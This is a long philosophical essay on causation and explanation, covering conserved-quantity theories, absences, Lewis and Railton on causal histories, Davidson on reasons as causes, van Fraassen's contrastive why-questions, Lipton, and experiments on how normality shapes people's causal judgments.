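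In *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, Hitchcock (1995) suggested that appealing to conserved quantities does not rule out all shadows as causal processes either. If a shadow moves across an evenly charged metal plate, the area in shadow always contains the same amount of charge. Salmon and Dowe both replied that the charge belongs to the plate. Salmon added that if the shadow carried charge, the charge in each part of the plate would rise as the shadow arrived and fall as it left. Hitchcock also asked how to define an isolated system, and so a conserved quantity, without already using the notion of causal interaction. One answer is to treat the whole universe as the only isolated system.

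### The chalk on the cue ball

Hitchcock's main objection applies even if Salmon and Dowe have correctly identified the causal processes. In his example, a cue ball carrying both momentum and chalk knocks the eight ball into a corner pocket. The momentum and the chalk both count as marks that the cue ball transmits, but only the momentum is relevant to the result.

In Salmon's model, the moving cue ball counts as a causal process, but the model gives no way to identify which of the ball's properties matter to the outcome. Conserved quantities do not solve the problem, because the ball also carries angular momentum and electric charge, which do not explain where the eight ball goes. Salmon's own example of the man who takes birth-control pills now counts against him. The pills dissolve and enter the man's bloodstream, so many causal processes connect them to his present state, but they do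 not explain why he is not pregnant.

Hitchcock observed that our judgments about relevance closely follow our judgments about counterfactuals. The eight ball would still have gone in without the chalk, but not if the cue ball had stayed still. He concluded only that a successful theory should make relevance look roughly like counterfactual dependence, not that the two are the same.

Salmon conceded the point in 1997, writing of statistical relevance and connecting processes that "both are indispensable" to explanation. Statistics help to exclude irrelevant processes. When a baseball breaks a window, the players' shouts also reach the glass, but we know that windows seldom break when only shouts reach them. Processes in turn help to exclude misleading statistics. Salmon described a businesswoman who takes an early bus on days when she has a meeting, and on those days finds fresh coffee waiting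 at the office. Her catching the early bus is statistically relevant to the coffee, but no process runs from one to the other. Their common cause is the appointment her secretary made the day before.

The combination deals with these examples, but Salmon did not work out the details, and it is unlikely to be enough in general. Suppose the pool player chalks her cue before every hard shot and never before a soft one. The chalk is then statistically relevant to where the balls go, and the cue ball carries it to the collision. Because there are no hard shots without chalk to compare, we cannot tell from the statistics and the processes together whether the chalk matters.

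Dowe tried to define relevance using conserved quantities alone. He proposed that a fact about one conserved quantity is causally connected to a fact about another only if some interaction links changes in the two under a single law. If a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge that does not affect its path, and then hits a second ball, no interaction connects its charge with its momentum, so the charging is irrelevant to the collision. To show that the chalk is also irrelevant, Dowe would first have to redescribe "chalking the ball" in terms of conserved quantities, and it is not obvious how. Redescribing the causes that economists and psychologists cite would be even harder, since their subjects have no conservation laws of their own.

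### The plant that nobody watered

Suppose a plant dies because its gardener slept all week instead of watering it. No process carried energy or momentum from the gardener to the plant in a way that killed it, so the conserved-quantity theory implies that the gardener's failure to water the plant did not cause its death. Many philosophers, including Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer, regard such failures as genuine causes and take this as a reason to reject the theory.

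Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, accepts the implication. He asks whether, by not throwing a rock through the window across the road one morning, he caused the window not to break. Most people would hesitate to say that he did. Dowe thinks absences stand in a different relation to what follows, which he calls *quasi-causation*. The failure to water the plant quasi-caused its death because the loss of water from its leaves and soil caused the death, and watering would have prevented the death by interacting with that process. He thinks we confuse the two relations because they play similar roles when we explain events or decide what to do. For example, someone who wants the plant to live has as good a reason to water it as to keep it away from weedkiller.

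This definition brings back the counterfactuals that Salmon wanted to avoid. Schaffer objects that it also depends on what would have caused what in a situation that never arose, although Dowe offers his theory only as an account of causation in the actual world. If we evaluate the counterfactual as Lewis does, we may have to imagine a world that departs slightly from our laws of nature, where our conservation laws may not hold.

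Dowe can reply that he is not trying to capture everything we ordinarily call a cause. He and Salmon described their theories as *empirical* analyses, which aim to say what causation is in our world and rely on physics for support. *Teoría de las cantidades conservadas* (Herrera 2024) examines whether Dowe's theory is really empirical or metaphysical. The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out that "cause" is not a technical term in physics, so a theory that departs too far from what scientists and other people mean by the word may no longer be about causation.

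Schaffer also argues that if quasi-causes do everything we want causes to do in explanations and decisions, they deserve the name "cause" more than Dowe's physical connections do. Dowe can reserve the word for physical connections, but then he has to give up the simplest form of the necessity thesis, because "nobody watered it" is a good explanation of the plant's death and names nothing he counts as a cause.

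## Is explaining an event or action just describing its causes?

"Nobody watered it" explains why the plant died, even if Dowe is right that this names no cause. Lewis can accept such explanations because he holds, in *Causal Explanation*, that an explanation need only give some information about an event's causal history, and that information can be about what the history lacked.

### What counts as information

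In Lewis's theory of causation, counterfactual dependence links the events in a causal history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on simple counterfactual analyses of causation. However, Lewis's thesis about explanation does not depend on his analysis of causation, because whatever causation turns out to be, events will have causal histories and people can give information about them.

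A complete explanation of a car crash would be the whole truth about its history, but nobody could know or state that, so people give parts of it instead. An investigator might trace a chain of causes: the blind corner and the oncoming car caused a swerve, a bald tyre and an icy road turned the swerve into a skid, and the drunk driver then made matters worse by braking. One can also describe a cause without identifying it. An engineer might say that a bridge fell because of some kind of resonance without knowing what set it off. Lewis reads "We have lungs because they keep us alive" as saying that lungs came from whatever process produces life-sustaining organs, which a Darwinian and a creationist could both accept.

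The stock example of an empty explanation is the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Lewis thinks that even this conveys a little, because it rules out at least one hypothesis about the causal history, namely that opium does nothing and the merchants who sell it watch for patients taking it and secretly give them a real sleeping drug.

The thesis extends to kinds of events. To explain why struck matches light, we describe what their causal histories have in common: friction, small hot spots, the release of oxygen and the burning that follows. Meteorologists know a lot about how storms are caused, although they have few exact laws about them. Lewis suspects that scientists seek such general knowledge of causal processes much more often than they seek general laws.

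Hempel compared a causal claim that leaves the laws and conditions vague to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. The note may be useful, but whoever holds it doesn't have the treasure. Lewis replies that a shipwreck has scattered the treasure over the seabed. Nobody will find all of it, but each coin is worth having and may be a clue to others. Even a complete DN argument supplies only one set of jointly sufficient causes, and somebody may want to know about earlier causes or the steps in between.

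### Railton's ideal text

The American philosopher Peter Railton arrived at a similar view while trying to improve Hempel's. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), he imagines an *ideal explanatory text* for each event. It would give a law-based account of every link in the causal network leading to the event, derive those laws from deeper theory and describe the mechanisms at work, at every level of detail. Such a text might be infinitely long, and nobody tries to write one. According to Railton, scientists want to be able to supply any part of it that someone might need.

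For chance events, the text derives a probability and then adds that the event occurred. Take the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus. If $\lambda$ is its decay constant, the probability that it decays within a time $t$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

In Railton's example, a nucleus has a mean life of 6.5 billion years, so its chance of decaying within a year is about one in 6.5 billion. If it does decay, the ideal text contains a derivation of this probability from quantum mechanics, but no reason why the nucleus decayed instead of surviving, because there is none. Lewis agrees that there is no such reason. We can describe the causal history of a chance event, he argues, but that history would have been the same if the event had not happened.

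Railton ranks actual explanations by how much they reduce our uncertainty about the ideal text. "The muon decayed because it was unstable" ranks low, and a physics textbook's account of radioactive decay ranks high. Unlike Lewis, he thinks some of the information can be about things other than causes. Suppose a weedkiller reduces a milkweed's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05, and one sprayed plant survives. Railton includes the spraying in the explanation because it put the plant in the state that gave it a 0.05 chance of surviving. But he is reluctant to call the spraying a cause of the survival, because it made survival much less likely.

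He also admits that his standard counts some trivial statements as explanatory. "The ideal text contains more than a hundred words of English" gives some information about the text, so it counts as explaining the decay. Railton considers requiring information about the text's content and not merely its form, but that would exclude the fact that the text has a probabilistic form, which is explanatory. He therefore accepts the trivial cases and ranks them at the very bottom of the scale. Lewis's thesis faces the same worry, since a great many truths contain some information about how an event came about.

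### The star that stopped collapsing

Lewis looked for explanations of events that might give no causal information. Suppose a beam of light enters an uneven block of glass at *A*, passes through *C* and leaves at *B*. Someone may explain why it passes through *C* by citing Fermat's principle, that light takes the path of least time. The glass beyond *C* helps determine which path is quickest, but it did not help cause the beam to reach *C*. Lewis doubts that this explains anything. If it does, he argues, that is because the listener already knows that the glass around each point bends the beam there, and so can infer something about the glass between *A* and *C*, which is part of the causal history.

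Lewis handles a medical example differently. Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies against it. His immunity consists in having the antibodies, so they do not cause it. Lewis grants that this is an explanation that provides no causal history. But he holds that it explains the fact that something or other protects Walt, which is not an event and so falls outside Lewis's thesis.

Lewis takes from Railton the example of a star that stops collapsing because any denser state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, which prevents two electrons from occupying the same quantum state. As Lewis tells it, the star had no denser state to enter, and no pressure held it up. He argues that we still learn something from this explanation about the causal history of the stopping, namely that it had no causes apart from those of the collapse. He counts this negative information as information,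 just as someone who asks about arctic penguins learns something on hearing that there are none.

The physics of this example is doubtful. A physicist interviewed by Web of Stories says that the pressure of a white dwarf's electrons sustains the star. This pressure results from the exclusion principle, because squeezing the electrons together forces many of them into higher-energy states. A real star of this kind therefore stops collapsing when an outward pressure balances gravity. That is an ordinary causal explanation, so the real star doesn't threaten Lewis's thesis, but his reply about negative information is wrong about the star's history.

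Lewis mentions a variant that avoids this difficulty. Suppose that space has an edge and that a moving object stops there because it can go no further. Compare it with an object that stops in the middle of empty space by pure chance. Neither stop has any causes beyond those of the motion. If the whole explanation were that there are no further causes, we would understand the two stops equally well, yet we understand the stop at the edge much better. Lewis could answer that mentioning the edge adds causal information, because it implies that the causes of the motion guaranteed the stop. But they guaranteed it only because of the edge, which he does not count as a cause.

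His replies leave the thesis with some content. He concedes that citing Walt's antibodies explains something without giving causal information, so an explanation can fail his test. But he can answer each counterexample either by finding some causal information in it or by denying that it explains an event, and it is hard to think of a case that would block both replies. This leaves the modest thesis that anyone who explains an event tells us something about how it came about, though the explanation may depend on something other than causes, such as the edge of space or, as some philosophers argue, a mathematical truth.

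### Causes however described

Lewis's causal histories consist of events, but the information we give about them depends on how we describe those events. The American philosopher Donald Davidson emphasized this difference. In a 1967 paper reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), he argued, as Strawson later did, that one event causes another no matter how we describe them.

Davidson also had a formal argument against treating "caused" as a word that joins sentences. Suppose it is true that a short circuit caused it to be the case that there was a fire. "There was a fire" is logically equivalent to

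$$\{x : x = x \text{ and there was a fire}\} = \{x : x = x\},$$

because the set on the left contains everything if there was a fire and nothing if there was not. Nero really did fiddle, let us assume, so the set $\{x : x = x \text{ and Nero fiddled}\}$ also contains everything. It is therefore the same set as the one on the left, and we can put its name there instead. The result is logically equivalent to "Nero fiddled". If exchanging names for the same thing and exchanging logically equivalent sentences both preserve the truth of a causal claim, the short circuit caused it to be the case that Nero fiddled.

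Davidson avoids this absurd result by taking the original claim to mean that there was an event $e$, a short circuit, and an event $f$, a fire, and that $e$ caused $f$. Someone who thinks that facts are causes can instead deny that exchanging equivalent sentences always preserves the truth of causal claims. Davidson himself says that such exchanges need not preserve the truth of claims about what *explains* what. He uses this difference to deal with sentences that name no suitable event. For example, he suggests that "caused" in "The fact that the dam did not hold caused the flood" means "causally explains".

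Davidson's distinction between a cause and our description of it also bears on Mill's view that the real cause includes every condition. Davidson concludes that when we leave out a condition, our description of the cause is partial, but the cause we have picked out is not. For example, when we say that a match lit because someone struck it, we don't mention that the match had to be dry. But this striking was the striking of a dry match, so it was not just part of the cause.

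Strawson objects to the common practice of saying that one event causes or explains another "under a description". He thinks that causation does not depend on how events are described, and that explanation relates facts rather than events. For example, a fact about a boulder explains a fact about the hut it flattened.

The two philosophers differ more over laws. Davidson thinks that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them under some description, though perhaps nobody knows the law. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Strawson agrees that strict mechanical laws may lie behind a preoccupied man's fall on slippery steps. But he denies that our ordinary explanation of the fall depends on a belief in exceptionless laws about steps and preoccupied men, or that it is any worse without such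 laws. We can often simply see one thing bring about another, as when a boulder flattens a hut.

### Could a reason be a cause?

Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. Wanting to turn on the light explains why the person flipped the switch, but it was not their reason for alerting the prowler. In a 1963 paper, Davidson defined the *primary reason* for an action as an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. He argued that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

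At the time, many philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected this. A. I. Melden, in *Free Action* (1961), discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. When we learn that he was signalling, Melden thought, we do not learn about an earlier event that pushed his arm up. We learn a fuller description of what he did, which makes sense of it in the setting of driving and its rules. Melden and others also argued that reasons could not be causes even in principle:

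1. A cause is logically distinct from its effect, so the connection between them is a contingent one that we discover by experience.
2. A want is logically connected with the action it explains, since we cannot say what someone wants to do without mentioning the action.
3. Therefore a want cannot be the cause of the action.

This is the *logical connection argument*. *Reviving the Logical Connection Argument* says that it once seemed a powerful obstacle to the causal theory but has since fallen into disrepute, and Davidson's replies show why. Suppose that *A* caused *B*. We can then describe *A* as "the cause of *B*", and "the cause of *B* caused *B*" is true by logic alone. This does not show that *A* did not cause *B*, because logical connections hold between descriptions, while causation holds between the events described. In any case, wanting to turn on the light does not entail turning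 it on, because one can want to and never do it.

Davidson accepted that a reason redescribes an action but argued that the explanation can still be causal. Calling an injury a burn, for example, redescribes it by mentioning its cause. Calling the driver's movement "signalling" may do the same.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré objected that explanations of actions, unlike ordinary causal claims, do not imply generalisations. If a man acted because someone threatened him, they said, it does not follow that he would do the same if the circumstances were repeated. Davidson agreed that we have no strict laws about threats and wants, but replied that we have none about rocks and windows either. If a law covers the man's action, it may describe it in terms of neurology or physics.

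Another objection is that people usually know their own reasons without evidence, whereas they learn about causes from observation. Davidson replied that reasons could still be causes, and that people can be wrong about why they acted. Strawson went further and treated our knowledge of our own motives as immediate causal knowledge, that is, knowledge of our desires as moving us to act.

### The reason she acted on

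These replies show at most that reasons *can* be causes. Davidson's argument that they *are* causes begins with the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Suppose a woman poisons Charles, who is in great pain. She wants to spare him the pain, and she also wants him out of the way. Either desire would make sense of the poisoning, but she may have acted on only one of them. If she did it because she wanted him out of the way, what makes that "because" true?

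Melden's appeal to the setting does not answer this question, since both wants belong to the same setting and fit the action equally well. Davidson answers that one want caused the action and the other did not. He presented this as the best available account, not as a proof, so a rival theory could defeat it by explaining the difference in another way. Philosophers call the demand to explain this difference Davidson's challenge. In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts describes it as the demand to connect an agent's reasons with what she actually does, and not only with what she ought to do.

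### The climber's grip

Ten years later Davidson described a case in which a reason causes a movement without being the reason for it. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. They cause the movement, and they would make sense of his letting go on purpose, but he does not let go on purpose. Philosophers call such a sequence a *deviant causal chain*.

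The causal chain can also depart from the agent's plan outside the body. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed that an agent does something intentionally only if the events roughly follow the pattern of the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman expected the bullet to kill his victim and did not consider the pigs, so on this view he did not kill him intentionally.

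Davidson was unsure whether this proposal worked for the pigs, and he thought nobody could solve the problem of the climber. It does not help to require that the climber's thought make him *want* to loosen his hold and that this new want cause him to loosen it, because the new want might also do so by unnerving him. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what that way is.

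One might suggest that a reason must continue to guide the movement. A climber who was letting go on purpose would shake the rope free if it caught on his glove, whereas a man whose hands were trembling might not. This difference is real, but if guidance is only a further series of causes, those causes could also produce the movement without making it intentional. If guidance instead means controlling one's movements *for* a reason, it assumes what the theory set out to explain.

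The climber case does not refute Davidson's view that reasons are causes, which he continued to hold, but he gave up hope of defining intentional action in causal terms. The case is not a counterexample to Lewis either, since the climber's want belongs to the causal history of the fall and helps to explain it. But someone who knew only that the want was among the causes would not know whether the climber let his companion fall intentionally or by accident.

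### Explaining by aims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that explanations by reasons are somehow causal as the dominant one, but it has always had opponents. *The Logical Connection Argument* (1970) accepted that no version of the logical connection argument shows the causal theory to be inconsistent, but held that we must still understand intentions *teleologically*, in terms of the ends they aim at. George Wilson and Scott Sehon later developed theories of this kind. In their view, the woman poisoned Charles for the sake of his comfort if she did it *in order to* spare him pain. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* explains that Davidson holds, and non-causalists deny, that having the reason was a cause or causal condition of the agent's bodily movements. Either theory can accommodate Aristotle's man who walks in order to be healthy because, as *Anscombe's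 and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* points out, Davidson's explanations are also teleological in form, and the two sides disagree only about what makes them true.

The teleological theory can easily explain why the climber did not act for a reason: he did not loosen his hands in order to be rid of the weight. The theory may also simplify the problem of free will. Sehon argues, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, that an action's causal history is irrelevant to whether it is free, in which case determinism is no threat to freedom. Other non-causalists try to give a fuller account of how reasons explain actions. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, argues that an explanation by reasons cites the value at which the behaviour aimed. Fritts notes the long-standing complaint that non-causal theories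 lack a positive thesis, and proposes to treat explanations by reasons as a kind of structural explanation.

A critic will ask what makes it true that the woman's aim was to spare Charles pain and not to be rid of him. It seems relevant whether she would still have poisoned him if a harmless drug could have ended his pain. But if she would have left the poison alone had she not wanted to spare him pain, then on Lewis's account that desire was one of the causes of her action. A non-causalist can reply that such counterfactuals are only evidence of her aim, and that the aim itself is a basic fact. Sehon holds that the most basic facts about aims do not reduce to anything else.

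Each side therefore leaves one notion unexplained, "in order to" for the non-causalist and "in the right way" for Davidson. The causal theory still has one advantage. The movement of the woman's hand towards the poison had physical causes in her nerves and muscles. If her wish to spare Charles was not among the movement's causes, it is hard to see why her hand made just the movement needed to fulfil that wish.

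## Why do we name one cause and leave out the others?

The woman could not have poisoned Charles without poison within reach, but few people would explain his death by saying that poison was within reach. A fire needs oxygen as much as a spark, but when someone asks why a barn burned down, we mention the spark. Mill thought that the real cause was the whole set of conditions and that people single out one to suit their purposes. His view leaves open what those purposes are and whether any rule governs the choice. Philosophers call this the problem of *causal selection*.

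Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that the same cause may explain an event to one person and not to another. In an example he takes from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, an Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to store enough food. So the rule for which cause we name may not depend only on the causes themselves, such as whether one is a change, like a spark, or was there all along, like the oxygen.

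In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) lists some of the rules that philosophers have proposed for choosing "the cause" of an event. By one rule it is the factor we can best control, by another it is often a factor we cannot control, by a third it is the unknown factor, and by a fourth it is the most variable one. Van Fraassen thinks these rules conflict because the choice depends on who is asking. He borrows a case from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a doctor explains a road death by multiple haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a defect in the brakes, and a town planner by tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and considers what would have happened if the driver could have seen round the corner, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and considers better brakes. Van Fraassen concludes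 that they are comparing the accident with different alternatives, not just picking whatever interests them most.

### The parts of a why-question

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can ask different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean "Why did he eat it instead of giving it back to Eve?" or "Why did he eat the apple instead of some other fruit?" "Because he was hungry" answers only the first. Van Fraassen represents a why-question as

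$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle,$$

where

- $P_k$ is the *topic*, the statement whose truth the questioner takes for granted;
- $X$ is the *contrast class*, which contains the topic and the alternatives to it;
- $R$ is the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of fact can count as an answer.

The relevance relation can vary even when the other two parts stay the same. Suppose a father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is impudent if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but helpful if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

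A direct answer has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$". For it to be true, the topic $P_k$ and the reason $A$ must be true, and every other member of the contrast class $X$ must be false. $A$ must also bear the relation $R$ to the topic and the contrast class, and van Fraassen thinks "because" conveys nothing more than this. We then judge the answer by how probable $A$ is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether other answers do better.

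On this theory, no explanation is complete in itself. Railton's ideal text contains everything anyone might want to know about how an event came about. Van Fraassen argues that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have the information needed for every explanation, including everything in Railton's text, but would have no explanation because it would never ask why. Craver would presumably answer that the explanation exists in the world even though the being has no use for it.

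### The tower and the shadow

If context determines what is relevant, a change of context should sometimes reverse the direction of an explanation. Van Fraassen wrote a short story to show that this can happen, even in a case like the flagpole.

The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower creeps towards them. He asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the place where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year, and the tower's height determines the length of its shadow.

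That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. The tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved madly. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In her account, it seems, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

To keep such a vow, a builder would have to start from the shadow he wanted and calculate the height, as a surveyor does. But his wish for the shadow explains the height, and he had that wish before the tower existed. Van Fraassen himself describes the change of context as a shift from one sort of efficient cause to another, namely a person's desires. The housemaid's explanation is also correct only if the Chevalier made the vow. If he built the tower in honour of the queen, no change of audience or interests will make the shadow explain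 the tower's height. The story therefore shows that the questioner's interests can determine which causes we look for, but not that they can turn an effect into an explanation of its own cause.

### Can anything explain anything?

In 1987 Kitcher and Salmon argued that van Fraassen's theory allows almost anything to explain almost anything, because it puts no limit on the relevance relation. Salmon later explained that a relation is formally just a set of ordered pairs. So we can take any fact and any true statement $A$, and define $R$ as the relation that holds only between $A$ and that fact (with its contrast class). $A$ is then relevant by definition, and "because $A$" is an answer.

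Their example was the death of John F. Kennedy on 22 November 1963. The contrast class consists of his dying on each of the other days of that year and his surviving the year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. An astrologer cites the positions of the planets at Kennedy's birth and derives the date of his death from them. The answer does well on all three of van Fraassen's tests. Astronomical records confirm the positions, the astrologer's theory makes that date far more probable than any other, and according to the theory no other fact matters as much.

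Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen did set a limit. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", so context chooses only among factors that accepted science already counts as relevant. Since astrology is not accepted science, van Fraassen can reject the question about Kennedy without evaluating any answers to it. Salmon knew of this remark but pointed out that nothing in the formal theory corresponds to it.

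Adding the restriction to van Fraassen's theory would exclude our astrologers, but not those of a society whose best science was astrology. Lloyd and Anderson accept this, and argue that we too can judge which relations are objective only by our best theories. They are right about how we judge this, but we also think that the other society's astrologers would be mistaken about why people die. Van Fraassen's theory implies only that we would reject their explanations.

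The restriction also leaves van Fraassen's theory dependent on an account of causes. He says that explanations of events typically pick out factors from a "causal net", meaning whatever structure of relations science describes. He explains how people choose factors from this net without specifying what belongs in it.

### Why Smith and not Jones?

Paresis is a form of paralysis that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Untreated syphilis therefore does not make paresis probable, so by Hempel's standard it cannot explain why a patient has paresis. Van Fraassen imagines a mother who asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when his brothers do not. "Because he had untreated syphilis" seems a good answer to her question. The same answer is useless if someone asks why the mayor has paresis when the other members of his country club, who have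 all had untreated syphilis too, do not.

The contrast matters, but it is hard to say what makes an answer fit it. The Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed that $A$ is a good answer if, given $A$, the topic is more probable than the members of the contrast class are on average. Van Fraassen objected that the vitamin C in Salmon's example would then explain why someone recovered from a cold instead of staying ill, although it makes no difference to recovery.

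Lewis suggested that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. He went to Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to visit friends does not explain the choice, because he had friends in both places and the wish could also have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

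Lipton showed that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. Monash's invitation would still pass the test, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Similarly, if Smith and Jones both had syphilis and only Smith developed paresis, Smith's syphilis passes the test because it could never have given Jones paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith developed paresis and Jones didn't.

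Lipton proposed instead that to explain why $P$ rather than $Q$, we must cite a cause of $P$ that has no counterpart in the history of not-$Q$. If only Smith had syphilis, his infection explains why he and not Jones developed paresis, even though most people with untreated syphilis never do. If Jones had syphilis too, we have to find another difference between them. Lipton modelled his proposal on Mill's *method of difference*, in which we look for an effect's cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not.

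The same idea explains why we name the spark and not the oxygen. If we ask why the barn burned today and not yesterday, we mention the spark, because there was oxygen on both days but a spark only today. If we ask why a fire broke out in one sealed chamber and not in another that contained only nitrogen, we should mention the oxygen, provided there were sparks in both.

Lipton's account also helps with a case that Lewis left open, in which a police officer explains a crash by citing the birth of the driver's grandmother. On this account, the birth does not explain why the driver crashed that evening rather than another, because it also preceded every evening when he got home safely. A true statement about an event's causal history can therefore fail to answer the question someone asked about the event.

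Lipton admitted that his model was too simple. It does not define a "counterpart", so it has no principle for excluding obviously irrelevant differences, such as the fact that Cambridge did not invite Lewis. It also gives no way to choose among several relevant differences between Smith and Jones. And it works poorly when there is no second case to compare. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose instead of falling because the temperature rose, but this explanation does not require another thermometer in which the mercury fell.

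Lipton thought that Jones often stands in for Smith as he would have been without the disease. Asking about Jones makes the comparison definite, because we cannot observe this healthy Smith or easily say what his past would have been. Smith might never have caught syphilis, a doctor might have treated it, or he might have been among the majority whose untreated syphilis never leads to the disease.

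### Departures from the normal

People who ask why a barn burned down are probably comparing the fire with an ordinary day at the barn, not with a barn that has no air around it, though they seldom say so. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that we generally call something the cause if it departs from the normal course of things, and treat what is normal as a mere condition. If a fire broke out in a laboratory that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, we would explain it by saying that oxygen had leaked in.

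What counts as normal depends on what is supposed to happen as well as what usually happens. When a plant dies for lack of water, we blame the gardener and not the neighbours, although none of them watered it, because only the gardener was supposed to. In 2009 Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that both kinds of norm affect which alternatives we consider when we judge what caused something. They thought this was useful because abnormal factors are often the ones it makes sense to change.

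Knobe and Ben Fraser tested how rules influence causal judgments in 2008. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reprints the story their participants read. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups regularly take them. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that Professor Smith had caused the problem, but were much less inclined to say that the assistant had.

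In 2015 Knobe and two other colleagues changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens, and people were less inclined to say that Smith had caused the problem. In a 2009 experiment by Roxborough and Cumby, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to take them but always did. Most participants picked the professor as the cause, so in this case the rule mattered more than the habit.

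### When either cause would have been enough

Both pens had to go for the receptionist to run out. Icard and colleagues asked what happens when either of two causes would have been enough. They supposed that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that they imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. When people imagine the cause absent, they check whether it was *necessary*, that is, whether the effect would have failed to occur. When they imagine it present, they check whether it was *sufficient*, that is, how reliably it would bring about the effect if other things varied. If $c$ is the probability of the cause, or more loosely how normal it is, then

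$$\text{causal strength} = (1-c) \times \text{necessity} + c \times \text{sufficiency}.$$

Let $a$ be the probability of the other cause, and suppose that both causes in fact occurred. If the effect requires both, the cause is necessary, so its necessity is 1, and its sufficiency is $a$, because it works only when the other cause is present. If either is enough, its necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1. Therefore

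$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} 1 - c(1-a) & \text{if both causes are needed,} \\ c & \text{if either is enough.} \end{cases}$$

With $a = 0.5$, reducing $c$ from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the cause less normal. Its strength then rises from 0.55 to 0.95 if both causes are needed, but falls from 0.9 to 0.1 if either is enough. The first result fits the story about the pens, and the second was a new prediction.

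The formula also implies that the normality of one cause affects the strength of the other. In an earlier experiment, Alex won a game by tossing heads and rolling more than a set total with two dice. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. The chance of a high enough roll is 1/36 in the first case, which gives the coin a strength of about 0.51, and 35/36 in the second, which gives it a strength of about 0.99.

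To test the new prediction, Icard and colleagues recruited 480 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 426 who had understood the story. Each person read one of four stories about Billy and Suzy. In one, they enter an office at the same time and set off a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector responds only to two people, others that one is enough, and Billy either had permission to be there or did not. Participants rated their agreement with "Billy caused the motion detector to go off" from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 370 usable answers, replaced broken rules with unlikely events. The average ratings were as follows:

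| The cause | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Is unlikely | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Is likely | 4.58 | 4.67 |

As predicted, people rated abnormal causes higher when both causes were needed and lower when either was enough. This counts against the view that people say "caused" when they mean "is to blame", since breaking the rule should then raise Billy's rating in both cases. Blame or dislike may still play some part. The effect of breaking a rule was smaller in the one story with a happy outcome, perhaps because people are reluctant to give wrongdoers credit.

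The formula also implies that when both causes are needed, breaking a rule should raise someone's rating more if the other person breaks one too. Knobe and Icard found this as well in a later study of 1,008 people. These results support the formula, but they do not show that people judge causes by imagining alternatives in the way that inspired the formula.

### What listeners learn

Suppose Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school, and you know she is good at one and bad at the other. If she says, "I got in because I passed anatomy," you would probably infer that anatomy was her weak subject. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested whether people make such inferences.

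They recruited 210 people online and analysed the answers of 154. About half saw an animation in which two balls rolled towards barriers. One ball had an 80 per cent chance of getting through and the other 20 per cent. Both got through and hit a third ball, which then rolled through a gate. The rest saw a version of the story about the motion detector. As before, the outcome required both causes in some versions, while in others either was enough. When participants had to choose one cause to explain the outcome, 89 per cent chose the abnormal cause if both were needed, but only 32 per cent did if either was enough.

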